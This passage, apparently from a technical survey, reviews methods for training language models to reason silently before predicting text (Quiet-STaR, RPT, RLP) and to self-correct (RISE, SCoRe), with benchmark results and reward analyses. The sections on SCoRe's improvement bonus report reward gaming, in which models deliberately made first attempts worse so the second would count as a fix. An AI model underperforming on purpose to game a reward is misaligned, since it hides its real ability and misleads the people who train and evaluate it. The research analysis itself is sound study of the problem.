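The update makes the first thought more likely and ignores the second. Each thought's reward is relative to the other's, so a thought can have a positive reward without being useful. If the two thoughts had lowered the mixed probability of "3" to 0.40 and 0.10, the first would still have a positive reward, although the model would have predicted "3" better without thinking.

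A thought can help only by adding computation, which lets an imperfect model reach the next word in several smaller steps. It adds no information to the preceding text, so a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it.

### Results on Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on technical web pages, then tested it on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA without training it on either. The model had to answer immediately, with no reasoning beyond its silent thoughts. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonSenseQA, and longer thoughts gave larger gains. Current models score much higher, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

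The scores also differ from ordinary accuracy because they measure the probability of the right answer as a share of the total probability of all the allowed answers. A model can raise this score by becoming more confident in correct answers it already ranked first. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, which reused the measure. Their run of Quiet-STaR on the same model gave similar gains, from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K and from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonSenseQA, so the result doesn't depend on one group's code or luck.

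The model can also use silent thoughts while writing out its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tested this on 128 GSM8K questions, taking a majority vote over eight written solutions to each. Accuracy was 40.6% without silent thoughts and 47.7% with them (52 and 61 correct answers), a difference small enough to be chance.

The type of training text mattered. With C4, a broad collection of web pages, the same method reached only 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonSenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues had expected technical pages to contain more tokens whose prediction would benefit from thought. Most tokens don't need it. For example, almost any model will predict "ning" or something close to it after "the person is run". Thinking barely improved predictions on average, and the improvement was concentrated on hard tokens, such as the name of the theorem that applies or the first words of the next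 step in a proof.

Some thoughts contained a relevant fact. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, the model wrote part of the reaction's equation, beginning with magnesium, just before the instruction to heat the metal. Other thoughts were rough drafts of the continuation. For example, the thought before the phrase "trickiest for students" was "in some sense - to be the more difficult".

Several design choices mattered little. Scoring at least two tokens ahead instead of one added 3.1 points on CommonSenseQA but only 0.3 on GSM8K, and looking more than two tokens ahead added nothing. Replacing the average over thoughts with the model's prediction without a thought lowered the scores by about 3 points on CommonSenseQA and 0.5 on GSM8K.

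In several Quiet-STaR runs, scores on the question sets eventually fell as training went on. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts changed over time because nothing in the training tied them to answering questions. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern, with GSM8K scores peaking at around step 100, so the reported gains depend on stopping training at the right time.

The other problem is speed. Huang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens normally and 52.7 seconds with a 16-token thought before each token. The mixing head can discount a useless thought, but this saves no time because the model has already generated it.

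### Removing the thoughts after training

Huang and colleagues tried to keep Quiet-STaR's gains without the delay. Cutting its thoughts from 16 tokens to eight saved time but lost most of the improvement. In Fast Quiet-STaR, they instead shortened the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then to eight, starting each stage from the previous stage's model. A last stage trained the model to predict text without thoughts. The table gives the average score in percent on four question sets, using the same probability-based measure.

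| | Thought length | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Seconds for 128 tokens (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 32.0 | 48.7 | 3.2 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2 | 57.5 | 52.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7 | 53.5 | 33.0 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, last stage | none | 41.0 | 54.4 | 3.2 |

On Mistral, the final model beat full Quiet-STaR while running as fast as the original model. On Qwen, it kept about two thirds of Quiet-STaR's gain. Starting with short thoughts and lengthening them didn't work, and going directly from 16 tokens to none lowered Mistral's score by 5.2 points. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, since Quiet-STaR got worse after step 100.

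The reason the last stage works is less clear. Its reward compares the plain model's loss on each token with the loss of the model that thinks first. Huang and colleagues intend this to make the plain model imitate the thinking one. But their formula, as published, raises the probability of a token when the plain model predicts it better than the thinking model, and lowers it when the plain model does worse. The result still suggests that much of the thoughts' benefit came from how they changed the weights during training.

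### Reinforcement Pre-Training: rewarding an exact match

Later methods instead made the thoughts much longer. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), in which the model can write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before it guesses what comes next. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends. Otherwise it is 0, even for a good synonym. Any text can therefore supply problems with checkable answers. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO updates the weights.

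Dong and colleagues chose this reward partly because they think Quiet-STaR's reward encourages a shortcut, in which the thought repeats the target token. The attention mask hides that token, so the model would have to guess it first. Still, the "more difficult" thought before "trickiest" shows that a thought can help by previewing the text instead of reasoning about it. RPT also rewards correct guesses, but it makes the guess explicit and gives no credit for a near miss.

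They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model first picked the tokens that were hard to predict, so that training didn't waste thousands of tokens of reasoning on easy ones. The table gives the percentage of tokens each version predicted correctly in new solutions, grouped by difficulty.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
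| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before training, reasoning made the predictions far worse. The prompt was partly responsible, since another wording raised the starting model's success rate from 3% to 6% in a separate test. After training, reasoning improved on direct prediction by three to four points.

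That matched the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model predicted each token directly in one pass, while the RPT model could write thousands of tokens before each prediction. The comparison shows that computation can substitute for model size, but not that RPT takes less computation to predict text.

RPT also improved ordinary problem solving. On 200 mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. After further RL on 256 problems, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7%, though most of that gap existed before the further RL. A third version, given ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0% after the further RL. This is a weak control, because the starting model had learned to reason at length and the human-written solutions probably trained that habit out of it. *LoopRPT*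 (2026), which adapts RPT to models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, provides a better control, in which continued ordinary training on the same data left scores on general benchmarks flat.

Of the methods in this section, RPT comes closest to self-correction at inference time. In its chains of reasoning, the model often proposes a continuation, writes "wait", and considers another before choosing one. But the starting model already reasoned this way, and Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often the second continuation was better than the first.

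### RLP: rewarding improvement over not thinking

In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues return to a graded reward. They compare the prediction after a thought c with a prediction made without one:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

x_t is the true next token, and p̄ is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the token without a thought. The reward is positive when the thought improves the prediction. Unlike in RPT, a thought can earn some reward even if the prediction is still wrong. To limit compute, RLP picks one random token per document and generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens there.

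RLP computes each thought's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the 16 thoughts from that thought's reward. The comparison with not thinking enters through the p̄ term, which is the same for all 16, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is proportional to Quiet-STaR's reward for a single token without mixing. In the earlier example where thinking lowered the probability of "3" from 0.50 to 0.40 or 0.10, both RLP rewards would be negative, but the thought that lowered it to 0.40 would still get a positive advantage.

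Hatamizadeh and colleagues correctly argue that, in this case, moving from worse thoughts to less bad ones still raises the average reward. They also report that the update speed of p̄ slightly affected the results, with averages from 38.8% to 39.5%. Under their published equations, it should have no effect, so the differences are probably noise or come from some detail of the code.

The larger departures from Quiet-STaR are the length of the thoughts and the use of negative advantages. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens during training, Qwen3-1.7B's average fell from 34.0% to 11.5%, while a limit of 2,048 tokens raised it to 42.2%.

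They also tested whether ordinary training could do as well with the same amount of computation. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy, in percent, on mathematics and science questions.

| Further training | Text used | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, equal computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

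The "equal computation" comparison favors ordinary training because it counts generating a token as equal to training on one, although training takes about three times as many operations. Generation is slow, however, and an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised training on the same number of documents. RLP also worked on plain web pages, where the average reached 42.1%.

RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 42.8% to 61.3%, but much of that 18.5-point lead disappeared in later training. After both versions had gone through the same SFT and RL, the lead was 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%). On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the score had more than doubled after RLP on 250 million tokens, following 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The model can't have learned that much science from so little text. More likely,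 it learned to reason before answering and to finish with a readable answer, which SFT would have taught it anyway. The remaining 2.8 points are better evidence of a lasting benefit, and a smaller model showed a similar lead of 2.6 points over continued ordinary training.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B. When both methods used the same documents, RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT 41.7%, although RPT received rewards on many more tokens. When the number of rewarded tokens was equal, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%, hardly better than the untrained model. RLP's inventors ran this comparison, but the result has a plausible explanation. Dong and colleagues had started from a model that could already reason, whereas a base model rarely guesses a hard token exactly, so GRPO would often get no training signal.

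### Choosing where to think

Most tokens don't benefit from reasoning, so several later methods choose where to apply it. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies RL to a few key tokens and ordinary next-token training to the rest. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) makes the model reason about the next segment of text, so one chain of reasoning covers many tokens. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to insert short thoughts while it writes a program. After this training, the model planned less before starting and reasoned less overall.

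The most detailed follow-up from 2026 is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues. First, gpt-oss-120b inserted thoughts at suitable points in ordinary text, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the result. In a second stage, the smaller model wrote its own thoughts and continued the text, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the original closely enough. This reward allows paraphrases, unlike RPT's, but it depends on gpt-oss-120b's judgment.

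With Llama-3-8B, the average on five reasoning tests rose from 4.8% to 33.9%. After RL on mathematics problems, the average reached 38.4%, compared with 16.5% for a model first trained on a similar amount of the original text and 12.0% for one trained with RL alone. Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model's thoughts, since that stage followed by the same RL already gave 34.8%. The starting model solved only 1.2% of GSM8K, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to produce an answer at all.

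The same recipe did little for Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Training it to imitate the inserted thoughts lowered its average on the five tests from 59.0% to 42.9%, and the RL stage raised it to 59.5%. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.7 points, while GSM8K fell by 1.6. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes this family of methods as an effective warm-up for later RL, which fits the Llama results. A model like Qwen3 has less to gain because its earlier training has already prepared it to reason.

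## Fine-tuning on examples of corrections

None of the training methods described so far teaches a model to write a correction after a wrong answer. The direct way to do that is to collect pairs of a wrong first answer and a right second one, and fine-tune the model to write the second after reading the first. For a problem x, a wrong attempt y₁, an instruction p to revise it and a right attempt y₂, the loss is

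$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,p)\right].$$

The wrong attempt is part of the prompt, so this loss doesn't directly make it more likely. In the remainder problem, the prompt would contain the solution that ends in 1 and the request to correct any error, and the model would learn to write the solution that ends in 3.

Trainers commonly get such pairs in one of two ways. They can ask the model to revise its answers and keep the revisions that succeed, which applies STaR's filter to two attempts. Or they can sample many separate answers to each problem and pair a wrong one with a right one. The second method produces more data, but the right answer is not a response to the wrong one and may use a completely different approach.

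*Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) trained a separate corrector model to revise a generator's output. Kamoi and colleagues object that the corrector got stronger fine-tuning than the generator. The second answer may then be better because a better-trained model wrote it, not because that model found an error. Later work mostly trains one model to write both attempts.

### RISE: several attempts in a row

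Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced RISE in *Recursive Introspection*. RISE trains a model over a series of attempts. They model the series as a Markov decision process, the usual way to describe a sequential task in RL. The state is the problem, the earlier attempts and the messages between them, and an action is one complete attempt. The next state adds that attempt and a fixed message, "The answer is incorrect. Please try again". The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

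Each round of training has three steps.

1. The current model attempts every training problem, once in the first round and up to twice in the second. It stops as soon as it is right.
2. If the last attempt is wrong, the program looks for a better one. In the teacher version, GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and writes five answers. In the self-generated version, the model itself writes 16. The program keeps the answer with the highest reward.
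3. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on the conversations from all rounds so far, giving more weight to attempts with a higher reward.

The first attempts are therefore new in each round, even when another model provides the better answers. In the teacher version, Llama 2 also needed some initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's conversations because it often failed to follow the format.

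The weighted objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \exp(r_t/\tau)\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where s_t is the state, ỹ_t the attempt, r_t its reward and τ a constant. With τ = 1, a right answer counts 2.7 times as much as a wrong one, so the model still imitates wrong answers, but less strongly. In early tests this favored easy problems, where most rewards are high, so Qu and colleagues centered the weights on the average for each problem. Using all the data this way worked better than keeping only the successes.

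### How much of RISE's gain is correction

At test time, the model made five attempts at each problem and got the same message after each one, whether it was right or wrong. The final answer was the majority vote over the five. The improvement over the first attempt therefore combines the effects of correction and voting, so a vote over five independent first attempts is a fairer comparison. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

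| Model | Training | First attempt | Vote, five independent attempts | Vote, five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 10.5 | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Initial fine-tuning only | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Teacher, one round | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Teacher, two rounds | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Teacher, one round | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
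| Mistral 7B | Self-generated, one round | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 45.3 | 69.7 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Self-generated, one round | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

The teacher version taught the models to use their earlier attempts. Before training, the models did much worse with five successive attempts than with five independent ones. After training, they did better with successive attempts, by 4.0 points for Llama 2 and 8.6 for Mistral. On the harder MATH problems, Mistral scored 18.4% with successive attempts and 9.5% with independent ones, while Llama 2 scored 10.4% either way. The teacher's answers alone don't explain the improvement. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the teacher's correct answers as ordinary single answers, it reached only 34.0% on GSM8K after five successive attempts.

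The self-generated version is much less convincing. Qu and colleagues report a gain of 6.6 points for Mistral, but the accuracies they give, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by 2.7 points, which is less than the untrained model's gain of 5.3. For Llama 3, nearly all of the benefit was in the first attempt, which improved by 20.3 points, while the gain from further attempts rose from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Voting over independent answers still did better. Qu and colleagues had the resources for only one round of this version and expect it to need many more.

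The fixed message can also lead the model to abandon a right answer. It was always true during training, because the conversation ended once the model was right, but it was often false in the test. In one example, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five don't grow. The model correctly answered 25, was told that this was wrong, and then answered 25, 35, 25 and 25. The vote still gave 25. Across the test set, Llama 2 changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones between the first two attempts and 3.9% between the last two. Some of that drop is probably due to selection, since answers that are still right after several rounds tend to be on easy problems.

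The skill also seems to depend on the prompt format. When Qu and colleagues used a Self-Refine prompt instead, the score of the Llama 2 model with two rounds of training dropped from 37.3% to 33.3%.

### Self-Taught Self-Correction

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, which each have fewer than 4 billion parameters. They used no teacher and did not tell the models whether their answers were wrong. In each round, the model samples answers to 500 factual questions and then samples corrections to those answers. They keep the corrections that turn a wrong answer into a right one and fine-tune the model only on the text of those corrections.

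They varied whether the first answers came from the original model or the latest one, which changes how the results should be interpreted. Phi-3-mini originally got 29.4% of the test questions right. When the trained model corrected those original answers, accuracy rose to 37.4%, an apparent gain of eight points. When the latest model wrote the first answers too, accuracy was 39.2% before correction and 39.4% after. Training on corrections had improved the first answers by almost ten points, but correcting them added only 0.2 points. Using the original model's first answers had made a model that was better at answering questions appear to be good at correcting them, a problem Kamoi and colleagues warn about.

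For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best score for corrections didn't beat the best score for first answers in any of eight set-ups. Each is the highest score from any round on the test questions, so the two may come from different rounds. Each set-up was run only once, and a one-point difference is only five questions.

The improvement in first answers is unsurprising, because the same weights produce both attempts and a correction is also a right answer to the original question. First attempts therefore change during training even when the loss is not computed on them.

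### Two datasets, with and without right-to-right examples

Kumar and colleagues compared the two ways of collecting pairs before they developed their RL method, SCoRe. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own answers to MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. "STaR traces" are records of two attempts in which the model fixed its own wrong answer, collected over three rounds. "Paired answers" are wrong and right answers to the same problem that the researchers put together, in a single round. Each dataset also had a version with added right-to-right examples, in which both attempts are correct. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

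| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR traces | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR traces, right-to-right added | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers, right-to-right added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

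The best result was a gain of 1.8 points, or nine problems. The model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 18 right answers wrong, and a split this uneven would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning on pairs mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, it corrected only four more wrong answers but made 61 fewer right answers wrong.

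Training on STaR traces made matters worse, probably because every trace begins with a wrong answer, so the model never sees a correct answer that it should keep. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers are correct fixed this, but it also halved the rate of wrong answers being corrected, from 5.4% to 2.6%. The rate of correct answers being changed to wrong ones fell further, to about a ninth of its earlier level. If the model had only become more reluctant to change answers, both rates should have fallen by the same factor, so it had probably learned something about which answers to keep. There is no sign of such learning with paired answers, where adding the same kind of examples stopped all changes in either direction.

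### The model's mistakes change

One cause of these weak results is distribution mismatch, in which the trained model makes different mistakes from those in its training data. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues had the model trained on paired answers revise two kinds of first attempt throughout its training: a fixed set from the original model and new ones it had just written. Its corrections of the fixed set improved a lot on the training problems and slightly on new problems, but its corrections of its own attempts got worse.

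This model's first-attempt accuracy hardly changed (52.6% before training and 52.4% after), so harder remaining errors are an unlikely explanation. The model had about as many wrong answers to fix as before, but they were no longer the ones it had practiced correcting.

A second experiment, on programming, points the same way but is harder to interpret. After training on paired answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. On its own programs, revision lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas before training it had raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The fixed set contained no correct programs that revision could break, and it came from MBPP, the benchmark used for training, while the model wrote its own programs for a different benchmark, HumanEval. But the share of its own faulty programs that the model repaired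 also fell, from about 17% to 10%, so broken programs don't fully explain the worse result.

RISE's results, however, suggest that another model's mistakes can be useful training material, at least when a teacher supplies the corrections. Mistral did slightly better when it trained on Llama 2's attempts than on its own (62.7% against 59.2% after five attempts). Llama 2 did worse with Mistral's attempts than with its own (45.2% against 50.7%), but this was because its first attempts were worse. It improved more over the five attempts (18.1 points against 15.1).

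### The model learns not to edit

The other cause is behavior collapse. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between the two attempts (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other), divided by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its solution, while the fine-tuned models made far smaller changes and often none at all. The model trained on STaR traces made edits about as small on new problems as on the training problems. For the model trained on paired answers, the distribution of edit sizes differed between training and new problems, which also suggests that it hadn't learned a way of revising that carried over to new problems.

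A small edit can still change the answer, so edit distance is an imperfect measure of collapse. The model trained on STaR traces alone changed its answer from right to wrong or wrong to right on 25.0% of the problems, compared with 20.4% for the untrained model, so it is very unlikely to have stopped revising. The clear case of collapse is the last row of the table, where no answer changed between right and wrong.

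On-policy data removes the mismatch, because the model practices on the mistakes it currently makes, but the model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. A model that writes the best first answer it can and then repeats it may do as well on the training problems as one that has learned to revise, and copying is easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues saw the same collapse when they used RL with fresh samples (see "Reinforcement learning over two attempts").

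### Other models and tasks

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three open models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on wrong and right programs, mixed with an equal share of ordinary single answers. The correction gains on MBPP were 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 points, or one, two and five programs out of 500. This agrees with the Gemini result, but it was not a collapse, because these models barely edited their programs even before fine-tuning. At that stage, 93% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong second programs were almost unchanged from the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

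Cho and colleagues also trained separate correctors and kept the first model frozen. This should prevent the mismatch, because training can't change the first attempts. The results changed by +5.0, −1.8 and +0.6 points, so keeping the mistakes stable was not enough on its own.

Fine-tuning can also produce corrections that don't work. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its activations as it wrote, and measured whether it restarted its answer. The model tried again more often when its training data contained more self-correction examples, but its success rate didn't rise. The experiment covers only one training recipe, which didn't alter the model's activations during training.

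The most favorable result comes from *Self-Correction Bench*, where fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced a model's blind spot to its own errors by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematical problems, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. But the experimenters planted the errors in the test, so it doesn't show whether a model can find mistakes it makes itself or would leave correct answers alone.

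Training on an unrelated task may also help a model correct its answers when it is told they are wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to look for evidence against their own guesses in a game about discovering a hidden rule. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the models were told each time they answered incorrectly and got up to five more tries. In one comparison, the trained model solved significantly more problems on both sets. In another, where accuracy was already higher, the gains could have been due to chance.

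Recent evidence also favors the model's own corrections over a teacher's. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to continue from partial solutions that contained an error. The model reached 87.5% accuracy on this task after training on its own successful recoveries, and 85.2% after training on corrections by a teacher with extra information. The dataset had only 76 corrections, repeated many times. Training on more teacher corrections made the model better at predicting unseen corrections, but its own output didn't steadily improve. Qu and colleagues describe the same pattern in models that only imitated expert conversations: the training loss fell, but the improvement didn't carry over to new problems.

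Fine-tuning may come too late in training to teach correction well. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead put errors followed by corrections into the pretraining data, using synthetic school mathematics. The resulting models reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text, without being prompted to revise. Their first attempts improved, although the models may have corrected errors within those attempts.

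## Reinforcement learning over two attempts

RL lets a model practice on its current mistakes, which a fixed set of corrections can't do, but it doesn't prevent behavior collapse. Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) after finding that ordinary RL also taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to leave its answers unchanged.

### Why ordinary RL collapses

In a test of ordinary RL, the model made two attempts at each MATH problem, and the trainer rewarded only the second and updated the model only on that one. Both attempts still improved together, and the gap between them didn't grow. The model also soon became much less likely to change its answer on the second attempt.

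As in fine-tuning, the model can score as well on the training problems by copying a good first answer as by correcting a flawed one. Rewarding only the second attempt doesn't change this, because the same weights produce both attempts, so training also improves the first.

If a model is bad at revising, copying its first answer immediately increases its reward. Revision lowered the untrained Gemini's score by 11.2 points, a loss it could have avoided by copying every first answer. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a similar collapse the same way. Their model writes a program to reproduce a chart image, sees the chart its program draws (or an error message), and revises the program. Its revisions made working programs slightly worse on average. After ordinary RL over both attempts, it repeated its first program 46.9% of the time.

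### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first makes copying unattractive, then trains both attempts together. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the two attempts, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stage I maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_2-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]\right].$$

The KL term covers only the first attempt and keeps it close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first attempt, so it has to write better second attempts. Kumar and colleagues set the term's weight, β₂, to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 applies to both attempts.

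Stage I gives up some accuracy, since a better first attempt would usually lead to a better second one. It is meant to produce an initial model that changes its answers often enough for RL to find useful corrections.

Stage II removes the strong penalty and rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improvement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)-\beta_1\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{KL}_i\right].$$

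KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences from the reference model on the two attempts, and β₁ is the ordinary KL weight, 0.01. With α = 10, the bonus adds 10 when the model corrects a wrong answer and subtracts 10 when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### The incentive to fail first

Taken at face value, this reward favors a strange strategy. The table shows the total reward for each outcome and how much of it SCoRe credits to each attempt.

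| First and second answer | Total | Total when α = 10 | Credited to first | Credited to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 1 + α | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 − α | −9 | 1 | −10 |

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. A model trained on the total reward would therefore earn the most by first giving a wrong answer and then the right answer it could have given at the start. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average total is (1 − α) × Accuracy@t1 + (1 + α) × Accuracy@t2, so with α = 10, higher first-attempt accuracy lowers the total if second-attempt accuracy stays the same.

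Kumar and colleagues avoid this in SCoRe by updating the first attempt's tokens using r₁ alone and applying the bonus only to the second attempt's tokens. A deliberate failure therefore earns the first attempt 0 instead of 1. The accuracies show no sign of deliberate failure. On MATH, the first attempt was right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it, up from 52.6% before training. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

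The second attempt's reward, r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), can be written as (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. Under the same rule, r₁ is already settled when the model writes its second attempt, so the −αr₁ term has no effect on the average policy gradient. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying r₂ by 11. It makes the second attempt count for more than the first and weakens the KL penalty by comparison, but it doesn't favor repairing wrong answers over keeping right ones.

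The bonus makes the updates less noisy. Multiplying r₂ by 11 would give every pair of right answers a reward of 11, even if the model had only copied its first answer. With the bonus, such a pair earns 1, so the largest updates come from pairs in which the answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong.

When both attempts receive the same reward, a model can learn to make its first attempt worse so that the second counts as an improvement. In a later experiment, Tang and colleagues rewarded the whole sequence for the quality of the second chart, plus a small bonus of 0.1 if it scored higher than the first. The share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The second chart beat the first in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.4% without the bonus, but the average score of the second charts hardly changed (84.3 against 83.9). Adding half of the first chart's score to the reward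 stopped the model from making its first attempt worse, but it then repeated its first program 55.6% of the time.

Cho and colleagues saw first attempts get worse when they rewarded a small programming model only for the difference r₂ − r₁. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also report seeing the exploit in their own training code. When they trained two open models with SCoRe, using α = 10 and separate credit for each attempt, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

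The reward that Cho and colleagues finally chose, r₂ − 0.5r₁, is 1 for correcting a wrong first attempt and only 0.5 for two right answers. They credit it to both attempts, yet their models' first attempts didn't get worse, probably because the models began by copying their first attempts. When both attempts are identical, the reward is 0.5r₁, so a better first attempt still raises it.

### Results on mathematics and programming

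Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 other MATH problems. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the programming set MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Neither model received any feedback between its attempts. Figures are percentages of all problems, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
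|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine prompts | 53.7 | 52.5 | −1.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The paper reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. This is the change in the correction gain, the second attempt's accuracy minus the first's, which rose from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. It did this on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. Correcting more wrong answers accounts for the other 1.2. The starting point was also unusually low, since Self-Refine's prompts alone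 had raised the gain to −1.0.

The gain of 4.4 points is still real. The model trained with reinforcement learning corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. The best fine-tuned model corrected 27 and made 18 wrong. The reinforcement-learning model changed no right answers to wrong ones on the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels.

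The pattern is reversed on HumanEval, where the first attempt didn't improve at all and the share of problems that the model repaired nearly doubled. One task was to count the even and odd digits of an integer. The model's first program looped over the number's characters and failed on the minus sign of −12. Its second program was the same except that it took the absolute value first. In mathematics, the model tended to write out more calculation steps in its revised solutions, which may have prevented errors without the model having located any.

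### What each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SCoRe one at a time and repeated the MATH test. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| RL on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
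| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Without fresh first attempts | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

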